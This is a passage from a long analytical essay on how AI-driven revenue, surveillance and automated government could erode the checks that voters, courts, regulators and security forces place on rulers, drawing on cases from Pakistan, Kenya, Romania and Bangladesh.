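Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend this argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays. They think governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power. If AI does most work more cheaply than people, the first reason disappears. A government would gain little revenue from schools, for example, because graduates would earn little taxable income.

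Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. Oil states also still need people to run ministries and armies, but AI might eventually do that work. The share of government revenue that comes from company taxes is one sign to watch. Those taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

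*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a similar process that needs no one to plan it. As AI produces more of the economy's output, more of the tax revenue comes from AI. The state then has less reason to develop its citizens' skills and loses less by taking away their rights. Redistribution could protect people from poverty, but they would depend on the state for income while the state no longer depended on them. That would give the government economic leverage over its citizens, the reverse of the relationship in Kananga.

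Hadshar argues that voters could become economically irrelevant to governments even if elections continue. In her stylised scenario, AI companies supply most of the US government's tax revenue by 2032. Governments would no longer have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and productive, and would mostly serve the companies.

This argument depends on how much influence voters have when they pay little or no tax. Pensioners pay relatively little income tax in many democracies, yet governments raise their pensions because they vote. Where officials count votes honestly and the ruler can lose, the ruler would still need support from citizens who have no economic value. AI income is more dangerous where elections are already weak, because a ruler who can tilt elections has less reason to fear those citizens' votes.

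Rentier rulers also differ widely in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences largely to whether rulers faced a serious threat of revolt. Drago and Laine argue that surveillance and drones could remove that threat. If they are right, Oman's history offers little reassurance, but they are describing AI much more capable than what governments have now.

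Some versions of the argument are overstated. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing the tokens (pieces of text or other data) that AI models process, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. The tax could pay for benefits, but it wouldn't by itself give citizens back their leverage, because a government that relied on it would depend on AI companies for its budget. In a comment on *The Intelligence Curse*, a reader objects that Norway and Congo, which Drago and Laine use as contrasting examples, differ in too many other ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes.

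AI might also enlarge the ordinary tax base. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that higher productivity could bring governments more revenue without higher tax rates, and that they could spend it on public goods that raise productivity further. If AI makes workers more productive and they keep their jobs, the government collects more revenue but still depends on them for it. The curse would arise only if AI replaced most taxable work, which has not yet happened in any country.

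### Countries that import AI

Even if AI replaces most taxable work, a ruler benefits only if the income from AI reaches them. Drago and Laine expect it to go mainly to the companies that develop AI, the countries where they are based, and the owners of chips, robots and electricity. Few weak democracies have many of these companies or assets. Most would pay foreign companies for AI and could lose some of their tax base.

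In a hypothetical country, 200,000 office workers each cost their employers $5,000 a year, including $1,000 in taxes. A foreign AI service then does each job for $2,000 a year, and the workers find no other taxed work. Employers now send $400 million a year abroad and make $600 million in extra profit, while the government loses $200 million in taxes. If the government collects 25% of the extra profit and 10% of the payments abroad, it recovers $190 million, nearly all of the loss. If employers hide half of the extra profit and the foreign company pays no tax, the government recovers only $75 million and is $125 million short.

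A country that sells office work to foreigners could lose tax revenue because of AI. The Philippines, for example, employs well over a million people in call centres and similar services. If foreign customers replace these workers with AI, the government loses the taxes on their wages, and the savings go to companies abroad.

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) predicts that rents from AI will move easily between countries, and notes that countries occupy different places in the production chain. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, argues that if a few companies dominate AI, they will take a disproportionate share of the profits. Most countries that import AI would then resemble oil producers before the 1970s. According to Andersen and Ross, oil did little harm to democracy in that period because foreigners kept the money.

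Those governments later took over the oil wells, but a government that imports AI would find a takeover harder. It can seize the computers in a local data centre, but the developers, newer models and chip factories are elsewhere, so even a government that owns the data centre may still depend on the company that sold it the AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares AI with the fight over oil and describes companies selling governments "sovereign AI" while exerting their own technological control.

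A smaller budget would make some kinds of patronage harder to afford. It might also force the ruler to tax more people directly, which could give them more leverage over him. But people who have lost their jobs may sell their votes for less and be more afraid of losing a place on a public works scheme. The overall effect on the ruler's power is uncertain and may depend on whether he runs out of money before his opponents do.

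### Data centres, minerals and loans

A government could still earn some revenue by hosting data centres. One that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a levy of $10 per megawatt-hour would raise about $8.8 million, less than 0.2% of a $5 billion budget. Raising 10% of the budget this way would take data centres drawing about 5,700 megawatts, far more than most poor countries could spare. The owners could also ask for tax breaks or build elsewhere.

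A state that owns the computers and has cheap electricity could keep more of the profit. Bhutan's state investment company has mined bitcoin with the country's hydropower, and the government has reportedly used some of the proceeds to pay civil servants. AI computing could also bring in money, but the state would need chips and customers as well as electricity.

Minerals are a more familiar source of income. Mining supplies about a third of the Congolese government's revenue. If demand for AI hardware raised mining revenue by 30%, total revenue would grow by 10% and mining's share would rise to 39%. This would be an ordinary resource boom with AI companies among the final customers. However, Ross's conclusions concern petroleum, and the evidence that other minerals protect rulers is weaker.

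A government can borrow to pay for surveillance even if it has no income from AI. Ecuador's ECU 911 network, which combines emergency services with thousands of cameras, relied on Chinese equipment and loans. A ruler who borrows $100 million for such a system over 15 years at 2% interest pays about $7.8 million a year. If he faces an election in three years, he can use the system until the vote while paying less than a quarter of its price, and his successor inherits the remaining debt if he loses.

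Smaller purchases, such as Georgia's €27,000 order for street cameras, don't need a loan. Refusing to pay taxes is a poor way to stop a purchase of that size. Taxpayers have more influence over the salaries of the police who use the cameras, because salaries are a large expense that the government has to pay every month.

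## Courts, legislatures and regulators

An audit office, a parliamentary committee, a data protection regulator or a court might stop a €27,000 order for street cameras. Unlike voters, these bodies can examine a single purchase and act between elections. Their success depends on a series of steps, most of which AI makes harder.

### Four steps from an abuse to a remedy

A check works only if someone learns of the abuse, a public body has the power to hear the case, that body rules independently, and the government complies. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these steps are 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance of a remedy is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.17, so about five abuses in six would go uncorrected even though each step is at least as likely to succeed as to fail.

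Reformers gain most by fixing the weakest step. Making exposure certain would raise the chance of a remedy to 0.34, while making jurisdiction certain would raise it only to 0.21. A government that wants to avoid checks has an easier job, because it can prevent a remedy by blocking any one step.

Adding watchdogs helps less when they all depend on the same court. Three watchdogs with entirely separate chains would have a 42% chance of securing at least one remedy. If they look for abuses separately but all rely on the same high court, the chance is about 29%. If the government then captures that court and cuts the chance of an independent ruling from 0.6 to 0.1, the chance of a remedy falls to 5%. These figures illustrate O'Donnell's warning that most watchdogs can do little without the courts.

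### What AI does to each step

A search of stored footage leaves nothing for the target to notice, whereas officers who follow someone for a month may attract the neighbours' attention. Governments can also hide how they use a system, as Georgia's did at first with face recognition, or how it works, as India's election commission has done with its matching software.

People who suspect they are under surveillance may be unable to challenge it in court. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) points out that Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement. In 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to secret surveillance by five votes to four because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it couldn't show that the government would intercept their communications. In 2015, by contrast, the European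 Court of Human Rights let a Russian editor challenge phone interception without proving that anyone had listened to his calls. Within two weeks, Russia enacted a law allowing its Constitutional Court to declare the European court's rulings unenforceable.

Judges who hear a case may have to rule on a system whose workings are secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's risk score when sentencing, although the company that produced it kept its method secret. In 2020, however, a Dutch court struck down the law behind SyRI, a government system that looked for likely welfare fraud, partly because the government wouldn't disclose how the system assessed risk and nobody could verify what it did. Judges can therefore rule against a system without understanding it. They can require the government to explain it and treat a refusal as a reason to stop it, though a judge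 who fears the government is unlikely to do so.

Surveillance can intimidate judges. In March 2024, six judges of Pakistan's Islamabad High Court complained in a letter that intelligence officers had pressured them and their relatives. According to the letter, one judge had found hidden cameras in his home, including in the bedroom.

Delay is the main problem once a court has ruled. Long after West Bengal had voted, India's tribunals had decided only a small fraction of the appeals over the state's voter roll. But because a program applies the same rule to everyone, a court can also review the rule itself in a single case. An order suspending the discrepancy category would have helped millions of people without anyone having to read their files.

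Governments can also keep surveillance equipment after failing to get legal approval to use it. Serbia's data protection commissioner found in 2019 that the interior ministry's impact assessment for face recognition in Belgrade didn't meet the legal requirements. After public opposition, the government twice withdrew draft police laws that would have allowed biometric surveillance, but it kept the cameras. An order to delete data is even harder to enforce, because a court can't easily tell whether a ministry has kept a copy.

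### Six systems in six countries

Sania, Ziosi and Barez studied how oversight works in practice by tracing six real AI systems through ten stages, from the original idea and the purchase to testing, oversight and current use. They consulted audits, procurement notices, leaked documents, official statements and press investigations, mostly in July and August 2025. They looked for features that enable any of six authoritarian practices, including the erosion of accountability and repression in anticipation of dissent.

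| System | Place | Use | Findings about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads number plates for police, businesses and residents | Police often give vague reasons for searches |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in public places | Operators have wide discretion, and regulation is a patchwork |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flagged possible welfare fraud | City ended it after bias audits |
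| Lavender | Gaza | Recommended military targets to Israeli forces | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines police, medical and other data, mainly on Uyghurs | Little public information |
| Sfera | Moscow | Face recognition in the metro | Exempt from legal limits on biometric data |

Sania and colleagues describe the checks on Lavender and Flock Safety as "symbolic safeguards", accountability processes that lack real enforcement. The Israeli army says that analysts verify each target Lavender identifies, but according to investigative reports cited in the paper, the analysts mostly checked whether the target was male. Flock Safety's police users must record why they search the database, but an auditor can learn little from a vague entry. Such a safeguard can be worse than none, because the government can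 show it to a court as proof that somebody is already checking.

Sania and colleagues expected the dangerous features to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear division. They also found that both centralised and scattered systems can escape oversight. The executive controls a centralised system like Sfera, and few other institutions can veto its use. Control of Flock Safety's network is divided between the private company that runs it and the police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations that own the data their cameras collect. Informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws, and nobody is clearly responsible when someone misuses a search. A court that can order one ministry to stop would struggle to do the same with thousands of separate users.

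These findings are tentative. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, sees a clearer pattern by regime than Sania and colleagues emphasise, with anticipatory repression in the Chinese and Russian systems and symbolic safeguards in the American and Israeli ones, but six systems are too few to settle whether the pattern holds. Sania and colleagues searched only for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later work, so their study cannot show which safeguards work.

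Most of the study's six cases aren't weak democracies. It classes four of the countries as democracies, China as a closed autocracy and Russia as an electoral autocracy. Russia's elections are hardly competitive. The mechanisms the study describes could still operate in a weak democracy, perhaps more easily. For example, if a city owns the cameras, a party contractor runs the software and a foreign company stores the images, each can refer a regulator's questions to one of the others.

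SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that officials are confirmed to have shut down. Amsterdam tested it in a pilot, let outsiders evaluate it, and dropped it when it performed worse than the existing process. Sania and colleagues recommend setting performance limits before a pilot begins. In a weak democracy, an official could then report that a system had failed its test without having to accuse the government of wrongdoing. But this would help only against systems that work badly. Sfera works well enough that, as of 2022, police had used it to detain 141 Moscow residents over protests.

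### Weakening checks lawfully

A government that can change the law that gives a court its power doesn't have to defy the court. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo called this process executive aggrandisement. Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time, usually through a parliament, a referendum or a court they already control. She found that open coups and blatant election-day fraud had become less common, while executive aggrandisement had become more common.

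Small changes to the steps of a check compound. If a government makes each of the four steps in the earlier illustration one-fifth less likely, the chance of a remedy falls from 17% to 7%. It might do this by narrowing the freedom of information law, moving some cases to another court, changing who appoints judges and weakening the penalty for ignoring their rulings. None of these changes would be as clear a signal to protest as a cancelled election.

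*Autocratic Legalism* (2018), by the constitutional scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, describes elected leaders who claim a mandate to change the system and use lawful methods to remove the limits on their own power. They tend to borrow each rule from a respectable democracy. Scheppele calls the result a "Frankenstate", because parts that work well in their countries of origin can form something monstrous when combined. An observer who checks institutions one by one may therefore find nothing wrong.

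At the start of 2012, Hungary abolished the office of its data protection commissioner, András Jóri, in a reorganisation almost three years before his term was due to end. The government replaced it with a new authority and chose someone else to lead it. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Hungary had broken EU law by ending Jóri's term early, but he didn't get his job back. Regulators who can lose their posts this way will think carefully before they investigate the interior ministry's new software.

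### Pakistan's 27th amendment

Pakistan's government changed its courts much faster. The cabinet approved a bill for the 27th constitutional amendment on 8 November 2025, and the president signed it five days later. *Shifting the Scales* (Malik, 2025) reports that many members of parliament said they hadn't seen the full draft before the government introduced it. The 26th amendment, in October 2024, had already given constitutional cases to special benches of the Supreme Court and made judges a minority on the commission that appoints them.

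The table gives the main changes in the official text, The Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025).

| Subject | What the amendment does |
|---|---|
| Constitutional cases | Moves them to a new Federal Constitutional Court, whose rulings bind the Supreme Court |
| First judges | The president appoints the first chief justice on the prime minister's advice, and the other first judges on that advice after the new chief justice has had a say |
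| Pending cases | The new court can take over any case, in any court, that raises a substantial constitutional question |
| High Court judges | The commission can have them transferred without their consent, and those who refuse stop work and face disciplinary proceedings |
| Later amendments | No court can question any constitutional amendment "on any ground whatsoever" |
| Immunity | The president and five-star officers are immune for life from criminal proceedings and arrest, except that a president loses this while holding another public office |

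Malik and JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025) both describe the immunity as covering civil cases too, but the lifetime clauses mention only criminal proceedings and arrest. The army chief also became head of all the armed forces. He already held the rank of field marshal, so he has the immunity and keeps his rank and uniform for life.

The commission, on which judges hold five of 13 seats, can also move a judge by promoting him. If a High Court judge refuses a promotion to the Supreme Court, the amendment treats him as having retired. High Courts still hear constitutional cases, but the Supreme Court no longer does. The commission could therefore promote a troublesome judge to take him off constitutional cases, and he would have to accept or retire.

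Two Supreme Court judges resigned in protest on the day the president signed the amendment. Four judges of the Islamabad High Court tried to challenge it in the Supreme Court. One was Babar Sattar, who had heard the case that exposed Pakistan's phone interception system. Court staff wouldn't accept their petition because the amendment had removed the Supreme Court's power to hear it, according to Dawn's *IHC judges seek SC intervention on 27th Amendment*. The judges argued that the new court couldn't decide the matter because it would be ruling on its own creation.

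The new court received an earlier case in which Islamabad judges had challenged the transfer of three judges to their court from other courts. One of the three had since become their chief justice. When neither the challengers nor their lawyer appeared, the court dismissed the appeal without ruling on whether the transfers were lawful, as Dawn reported in *Judges transfer case*.

The government had a case for some reform. Malik notes that the Supreme Court had a backlog of 56,169 cases, though the amendment does little for the estimated 2.3 million cases waiting in other courts. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, accepts that the Supreme Court had sometimes intruded on parliament's role. But according to Pakistan Link's *ICJ Report Sees 'Judicial Capture' in Pakistan after 26th, 27th Constitutional Amendments* (2026), the commission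 concludes that the two amendments led to "systemic judicial capture", and observes that this happened without any open removal of judges.

A year later, in November 2026, the Human Rights Commission of Pakistan criticised the new court for restricting the High Court in Peshawar, the capital of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. The central authorities had imposed an emergency and governor's rule on that province, and police had arrested large numbers of Imran Khan's supporters in October, according to The Tribune's *Pakistan human rights body warns of escalating threats to democracy* (2026).

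None of this involved AI, but a challenge to AI surveillance in Pakistan can now start in a High Court and end up before a court whose first judges the prime minister helped choose and which no other court can overrule.

### Three annulled elections

Courts in weak democracies sometimes rule against a government even when its hold on power is at stake. Kenya's Supreme Court and Malawi's Constitutional Court each annulled the re-election of a sitting president. Romania's Constitutional Court stopped a presidential election between its two rounds because of an alleged online influence campaign.

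| | Kenya | Malawi | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | August 2017 | May 2019 | November 2024 |
| Time until the ruling | 24 days | Over 8 months | 12 days |
| Main evidence | Flaws in sending and verifying results | Altered tally sheets | Declassified intelligence documents |
| Leader in the annulled vote | Uhuru Kenyatta, president | Peter Mutharika, president | Călin Georgescu, outsider |
| Winner of the new election | Kenyatta, 98% | Lazarus Chakwera, 59% | Nicușor Dan, 54% |

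Kenya's electoral commission announced that Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by 54% to 45%. The Supreme Court ordered the commission to open its computer servers to inspection. The commission didn't fully comply, and the majority of judges counted this as evidence against it. The court voted four to two to annul the election because the commission hadn't followed the law in transmitting and checking the results, but it didn't find that Odinga had won.

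Kenyatta accepted the ruling but called the judges crooks and promised to "fix" the court. Odinga demanded changes to the electoral commission and boycotted the new election when he didn't get them. The day before the Supreme Court was due to hear a request to postpone the election, gunmen shot and wounded the deputy chief justice's driver. Only two judges came to court, too few to hear the case. Turnout fell from almost 80% to under 40%, and Kenyatta won. The ruling had a better effect in 2022, when the commission put images of the result forms from nearly every polling station online and the court unanimously upheld William Ruto's narrow victory.

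In Malawi, officials used correction fluid on many tally sheets. During the case, the judges reported that someone had tried to bribe them, and a court later convicted a prominent banker over the attempt. The army protected the judges when they arrived to deliver their ruling. Shortly before the new election, the government announced that the chief justice would go on leave until he retired, but lawyers and judges protested and the High Court blocked the move. President Mutharika lost the new election and left office. He won the presidency back in 2025, which suggests that leaving peacefully in 2020 was not a bad decision for him.

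Romania's case is much less clear. Georgescu, a far-right candidate with very low poll ratings until shortly before the vote, came first in the first round with 23%. The Constitutional Court validated the result on 2 December. Two days later, the president declassified intelligence documents describing a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok. On 6 December, with Romanians abroad already voting in the second round, the court annulled the whole election on its own initiative. Officials barred Georgescu from the new election, held in May 2025. George Simion, a nationalist who had backed him, easily won the first round but lost the second to Dan.

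### Kenya's identity database

Kenyan courts have also ruled on the kind of government database that AI surveillance needs. In 2019 the government registered more than 35 million people for a new digital identity scheme, Huduma Namba, and collected their fingerprints and photographs. The law behind it also allowed officials to collect DNA and record the exact location of people's homes. In January 2020 the High Court struck down both powers. It let the rest of the scheme continue only if the government first introduced adequate rules to protect the data and to stop the scheme from excluding people.

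Kenya's government issued regulations for Huduma Namba, a digital ID scheme, and began to hand out cards. In October 2021 the High Court ruled the rollout unlawful because officials hadn't assessed the risks to people's data, as a 2019 law required. The next government abandoned Huduma Namba, then launched a similar scheme called Maisha Namba. Judges suspended Maisha Namba for a time, but it went ahead.

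Worldcoin, a private cryptocurrency project, scanned Kenyans' irises and offered them digital tokens in return. In 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that the company had not obtained valid consent and gave it seven days to delete the data under the data protection commissioner's supervision.

The judges in these cases delayed a national identity database and made it less intrusive, but they didn't stop it. A delay can still be valuable if an election takes place during it. The ban on collecting DNA may matter more, because a government can't misuse data it never collected.

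### What the successful cases shared

The quality of the evidence doesn't explain why courts acted in Kenya and Malawi but not elsewhere. The petitioners there proved only that officials had mishandled the process. Venezuela's opposition could show who had won, but the country's courts did nothing.

Kenya's constitution gives the Supreme Court the power to hear disputes over presidential elections and requires it to rule within 14 days, so the court couldn't delay its decision until well into the new term. In both Kenya and Malawi, the president couldn't quickly replace the judges, and lawyers were willing to defend them in public. Both presidents complied with the rulings. Malawi's army protected the judges, whereas Venezuela's stayed loyal to Maduro.

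These cases are unusual, and the outcome can depend on a single judge. Uganda's Supreme Court found serious breaches of the law in the 2001 and 2006 presidential elections, but upheld President Yoweri Museveni's victory by three votes to two and then by four to three. The majority held that the breaches hadn't substantially affected the results. Kenya's court didn't require proof that the flaws had changed the outcome. That approach makes it much easier for a court to restrain a ruler who controls the records, but it also lets the court overturn an election whose winner had more votes.

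### Annulment as an abuse

A captured court can use the same power to keep a losing ruler in office. In Côte d'Ivoire in 2010, the electoral commission announced that Alassane Ouattara had beaten President Laurent Gbagbo by 54% to 46%. The Constitutional Council, led by an ally of Gbagbo, cancelled the votes from seven northern departments where Ouattara was strong, which gave Gbagbo a 51% victory. About 3,000 people died in the conflict that followed.

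In 2019, Turkey's election board annulled the opposition's victory in Istanbul's mayoral election after the ruling party complained. Ekrem İmamoğlu, the opposition candidate, had won by about 13,000 votes, and he won the new election by about 800,000. Many voters evidently saw the annulment as an abuse and punished the ruling party for it.

Romania's annulment differs from both. The governing parties could have hoped to gain from it, since their prime minister had narrowly missed the second round, but their joint candidate also missed it in the 2025 rerun. The court's reasoning still sets a worrying precedent. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts shouldn't annul elections based on classified intelligence alone, and should annul them on their own initiative only in exceptional circumstances.

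AI makes that warning more important. Synthetic videos and fake accounts will probably appear in almost every election, so a losing government can nearly always find some. The evidence that such material changes many votes is weak, and intelligence reports about its origin are hard for outsiders to check. If the presence of AI manipulation is enough to annul a vote, a ruler with a compliant court can cancel almost any defeat. A safer standard would require public evidence, a chance for the winner to answer it, and some reason to think the manipulation was large enough to affect the result. Paper tally sheets meet the first requirement far better than a secret service's account of who ran a TikTok campaign.

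### Courts against AI workforces

All of these cases moved at a human pace. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and levels of ability. She doubts they will automatically carry over to AI workforces, which might bypass them.

AI could let a government issue regulations faster than its constitutional court can review them. Suppose a government issues 20 regulations a month and the court can examine 10. If AI lets ministries write 2,000 a month, the court can examine only one in 200. The government could also replace each regulation the court strikes down with a slightly different one the next day. Language models can already draft legal texts, so a weaker version of this problem can arise without superintelligence. At present, though, ministers have to approve regulations and officials have to apply them, which slows the government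 down too.

Courts and legislatures can use AI too, and Hadshar supports giving several branches of government access to the best systems. A court could use software to read all 2,000 regulations and pick out the 50 that most clearly conflict with the constitution. Brazil's federal audit court has done something similar since 2017, using a program called Alice to search tender documents for signs of irregularities.

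The strength of this reply depends on which step is failing. AI can help a watchdog find abuses and prepare a case. In the earlier illustration, raising the chance of exposure from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of a remedy from 17% to 30%. If the government has captured the court and the chance of an independent ruling is only 0.1, the same improvement raises the chance of a remedy from 3% to 5%. Better software wouldn't make Pakistan's new constitutional court more independent. The reply is much stronger for a country with honest but overworked judges than for one where the prime minister chooses them.

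Others may be able to influence a court through the AI it uses. Hadshar expects that in ten or 20 years there will be so much material that nobody can keep up without AI, and she asks how a supreme court will analyse information then. A justice ministry that buys the system that summarises evidence for judges could slant the summaries without threatening or bribing anyone. A legislature that relies on the executive's system for budget analysis would have the same weakness. Each branch would need to choose and test its own system, but in a poor country they may all end up renting from the same foreign company.

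Stronger regulators also create a risk. Hadshar warns that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for the companies to seize power but easier for officials to abuse theirs. If a regulator had access to every company's models and customer records, a government that already knew how to replace regulators would have a strong reason to take it over.

The law can also keep the government from acting faster than people and courts can respond. In Georgia, a fine for blocking a road stands unless the person appeals in time. Under a different law, an automated decision could have no effect until the person had received it and had a chance to contest it, and a court could suspend every decision made under the same rule. The government would then gain little from being able to make a million decisions overnight. But this works only if the people or machines that carry out the decisions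 stop when a judge orders them to.

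## Soldiers, officials and suppliers who can refuse

A ruler who ignores a judge's order or stays on after losing an election needs other people to carry out his decision. Police have to keep arresting protesters, election officials have to publish the false total, and clerks have to keep paying salaries. He can ignore judges and voters if nearly all of these people obey, but he falls if enough of them refuse, even if he controls the courts. A court ruling or an election result restrains him largely because it gives them a reason to disobey.

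In December 2016 the Gambia's electoral commission announced that President Yahya Jammeh had lost the election after 22 years in power. He conceded, then changed his mind a week later, and soldiers occupied the commission's offices. The commission's chairman stood by the result and fled abroad. When neighbouring states sent troops in January, the army chief said he wouldn't involve his soldiers in a stupid fight, and Jammeh left the country. The chairman and the army chief had both refused to help Jammeh stay in power, though the foreign troops made the army chief's choice much easier.

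AI could let a ruler do without some of the soldiers, officials and suppliers who can refuse him, or find out in advance which of them would refuse. It also makes him depend on foreign companies that may refuse to supply him.

### Paying the people who matter

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out selectorate theory, the best-known theory of whom a ruler has to satisfy. The selectorate is everyone with some recognised say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support he needs. In a fair election the coalition is roughly half of the voters, while in a military regime it may be a few hundred officers.

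A ruler with $100 million to spend can give $100,000 each to a coalition of 1,000 people, but only $10 each to a coalition of 10 million. If he needs the larger coalition, he does better to spend the money on roads and schools. Rulers with small coalitions therefore tend to reward their supporters privately and neglect everyone else.

Supporters are also more loyal when the coalition is a small part of the selectorate. Suppose a ruler pays each supporter $20,000 a year and a challenger promises $50,000. Once in power, the challenger can choose any 1,000 people from a selectorate of 100,000. A supporter who helps him therefore has about a 1% chance of a lasting place in the coalition. That makes the promise worth $500 a year on average, so the supporter stays with the ruler. If the coalition were half of the selectorate, the promise would be worth $25,000 a year and the supporter might switch.

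If AI did the work of half of those 1,000 supporters, the ruler would have fewer people to pay, and each of them would be easier to replace. The theory implies that those who remained would become more loyal. But Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the book's statistical results disappear after properly adjusting for how democratic each country is. The theory also explains little about people who refuse orders for reasons other than pay, such as a soldier who won't shoot at students.

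### When security forces change sides

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Campaigns succeeded much more often when security forces changed sides or refused orders. Large nonviolent campaigns were more likely to cause such defections, partly because soldiers were more likely to have friends and relatives in the crowd.

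These figures probably overstate how much defection matters. Soldiers have good reason to abandon a ruler who is about to fall anyway, so some defections result from a campaign's success. But a ruler who has lost his army has few ways to recover, even if the army left him late.

Chenoweth reported in 2020 that nonviolent campaigns had succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time since 2010. Average peak participation had also fallen, from 2.7% of the population to 1.3%. Better surveillance may be one reason, but Chenoweth also blames the campaigns' heavy reliance on street demonstrations. Governments have also learned from one another's mistakes.

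Rulers can also choose forces that are less likely to refuse. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy, which rules a mostly Shia population, had recruited many of its police from abroad before the 2011 uprising, and the police put down the uprising with help from Saudi Arabia. One refusal, even by a general, achieves little if the ruler has someone else to send. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but other commanders obeyed, and a court martial sent Xu to prison.

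### Bangladesh, August 2024

In Bangladesh, the army's refusal brought down a government that had spent heavily on surveillance. Sheikh Hasina, prime minister since 2009, won another term in January 2024 after the authorities arrested thousands of opposition leaders and workers and her main rivals boycotted the vote.

Bangladesh spent nearly $190 million on surveillance and spyware between 2015 and 2025, according to an investigation by the non-profit Tech Global Institute, reported by Dhaka Stream. The institute identified at least 160 technologies. The Daily Star reports a different count from the institute, of more than 200 devices and programs between 2016 and 2024, including face recognition and equipment that imitates mobile phone masts. Channel i Online reports that purchases increased around the 2018 and 2024 elections.

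Much of this equipment served the National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre (NTMC), which could intercept calls and messages. Police, paramilitary forces and intelligence agencies had access to what it collected. *Surveillance and profiling of protesters under the interim government* (2025), by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), adds that one paramilitary force could scan people's fingerprints in the street and retrieve their identity, travel and criminal records. These systems included much more than AI, and it isn't clear how much the authorities used face recognition against the protesters of 2024.

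The government had also tried to ensure its own forces were loyal. *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), describes how three intelligence agencies checked the party sympathies of candidates for mid-level and senior police posts and of the candidates' relatives. Hasina personally approved the most senior appointments. In the army, officers the government considered disloyal missed promotions or received remote postings. The army chief, General Waker-Uz-Zaman, was related to Hasina by marriage.

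The protests began after a court restored a quota that reserved 30% of public jobs for descendants of people who fought for independence. In mid-July 2024, armed supporters of Hasina's party attacked students, and police then used shotguns and military rifles against the growing crowds. The government cut the internet, which probably also reduced what the NTMC could monitor. On the night of 19 July, the government imposed a curfew and sent in the army.

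In the arrests that followed, the NTMC's surveillance helped police find people. Officers seized six student leaders and forced them to call off the protests on camera, but the video was so obviously coerced that it caused more anger. Police and paramilitary forces reported 11,702 arrests. A former senior official told OHCHR that only about 30% of arrests, which would be about 3,500, were based on information about what the person had done. Police had picked up the rest for reasons such as being young and unemployed, or having no identity card. Even with the NTMC's help, police seem to have relied mostly on guesswork.

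The protests died down in late July and resumed in early August, with protesters now demanding Hasina's resignation. By then many soldiers were quietly refusing to shoot. One mid-level commander told his officers to shoot only at "miscreants", a word vague enough to let them hold their fire. On 3 August junior officers told Zaman at a large meeting that they didn't want to shoot at protesters. Some also feared losing their chance to serve as UN peacekeepers, because the UN excludes soldiers whom it reasonably believes to have violated human rights.

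Accounts of the next evening differ. *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024) reports that the generals decided that night not to fire on civilians, and that Zaman told Hasina's office his soldiers couldn't enforce the curfew. OHCHR found instead that he and other security chiefs assured her they could hold the capital, and that he told her otherwise only late the next morning. The army didn't answer the UN investigators' questions, so we may never know which account is right. If the UN version is right, Hasina based her last plans on a promise that her army chief couldn't or wouldn't keep.

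On 5 August hundreds of thousands of people marched on central Dhaka. Police fired at them in many places, but the army and border guards mostly let them through. Soldiers did shoot at protesters outside one shopping centre. Hasina left by helicopter at about 2 p.m., shortly before the crowd reached her residence.

The army's refusal ended Hasina's rule, but it was never complete and came too late for the people the police had already killed. The army had earlier protected police units while they shot at crowds, and it had joined the mass arrests. As many as 1,400 people may have died in three weeks, about one in eight of them children.

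The government used surveillance to identify whom to arrest, but it needed thousands of armed people who would obey orders to stop a crowd of that size from reaching the prime minister's residence. Vetting hadn't provided enough of them, perhaps because it tested whether officers supported the party in ordinary times rather than whether they would shoot at unarmed people.

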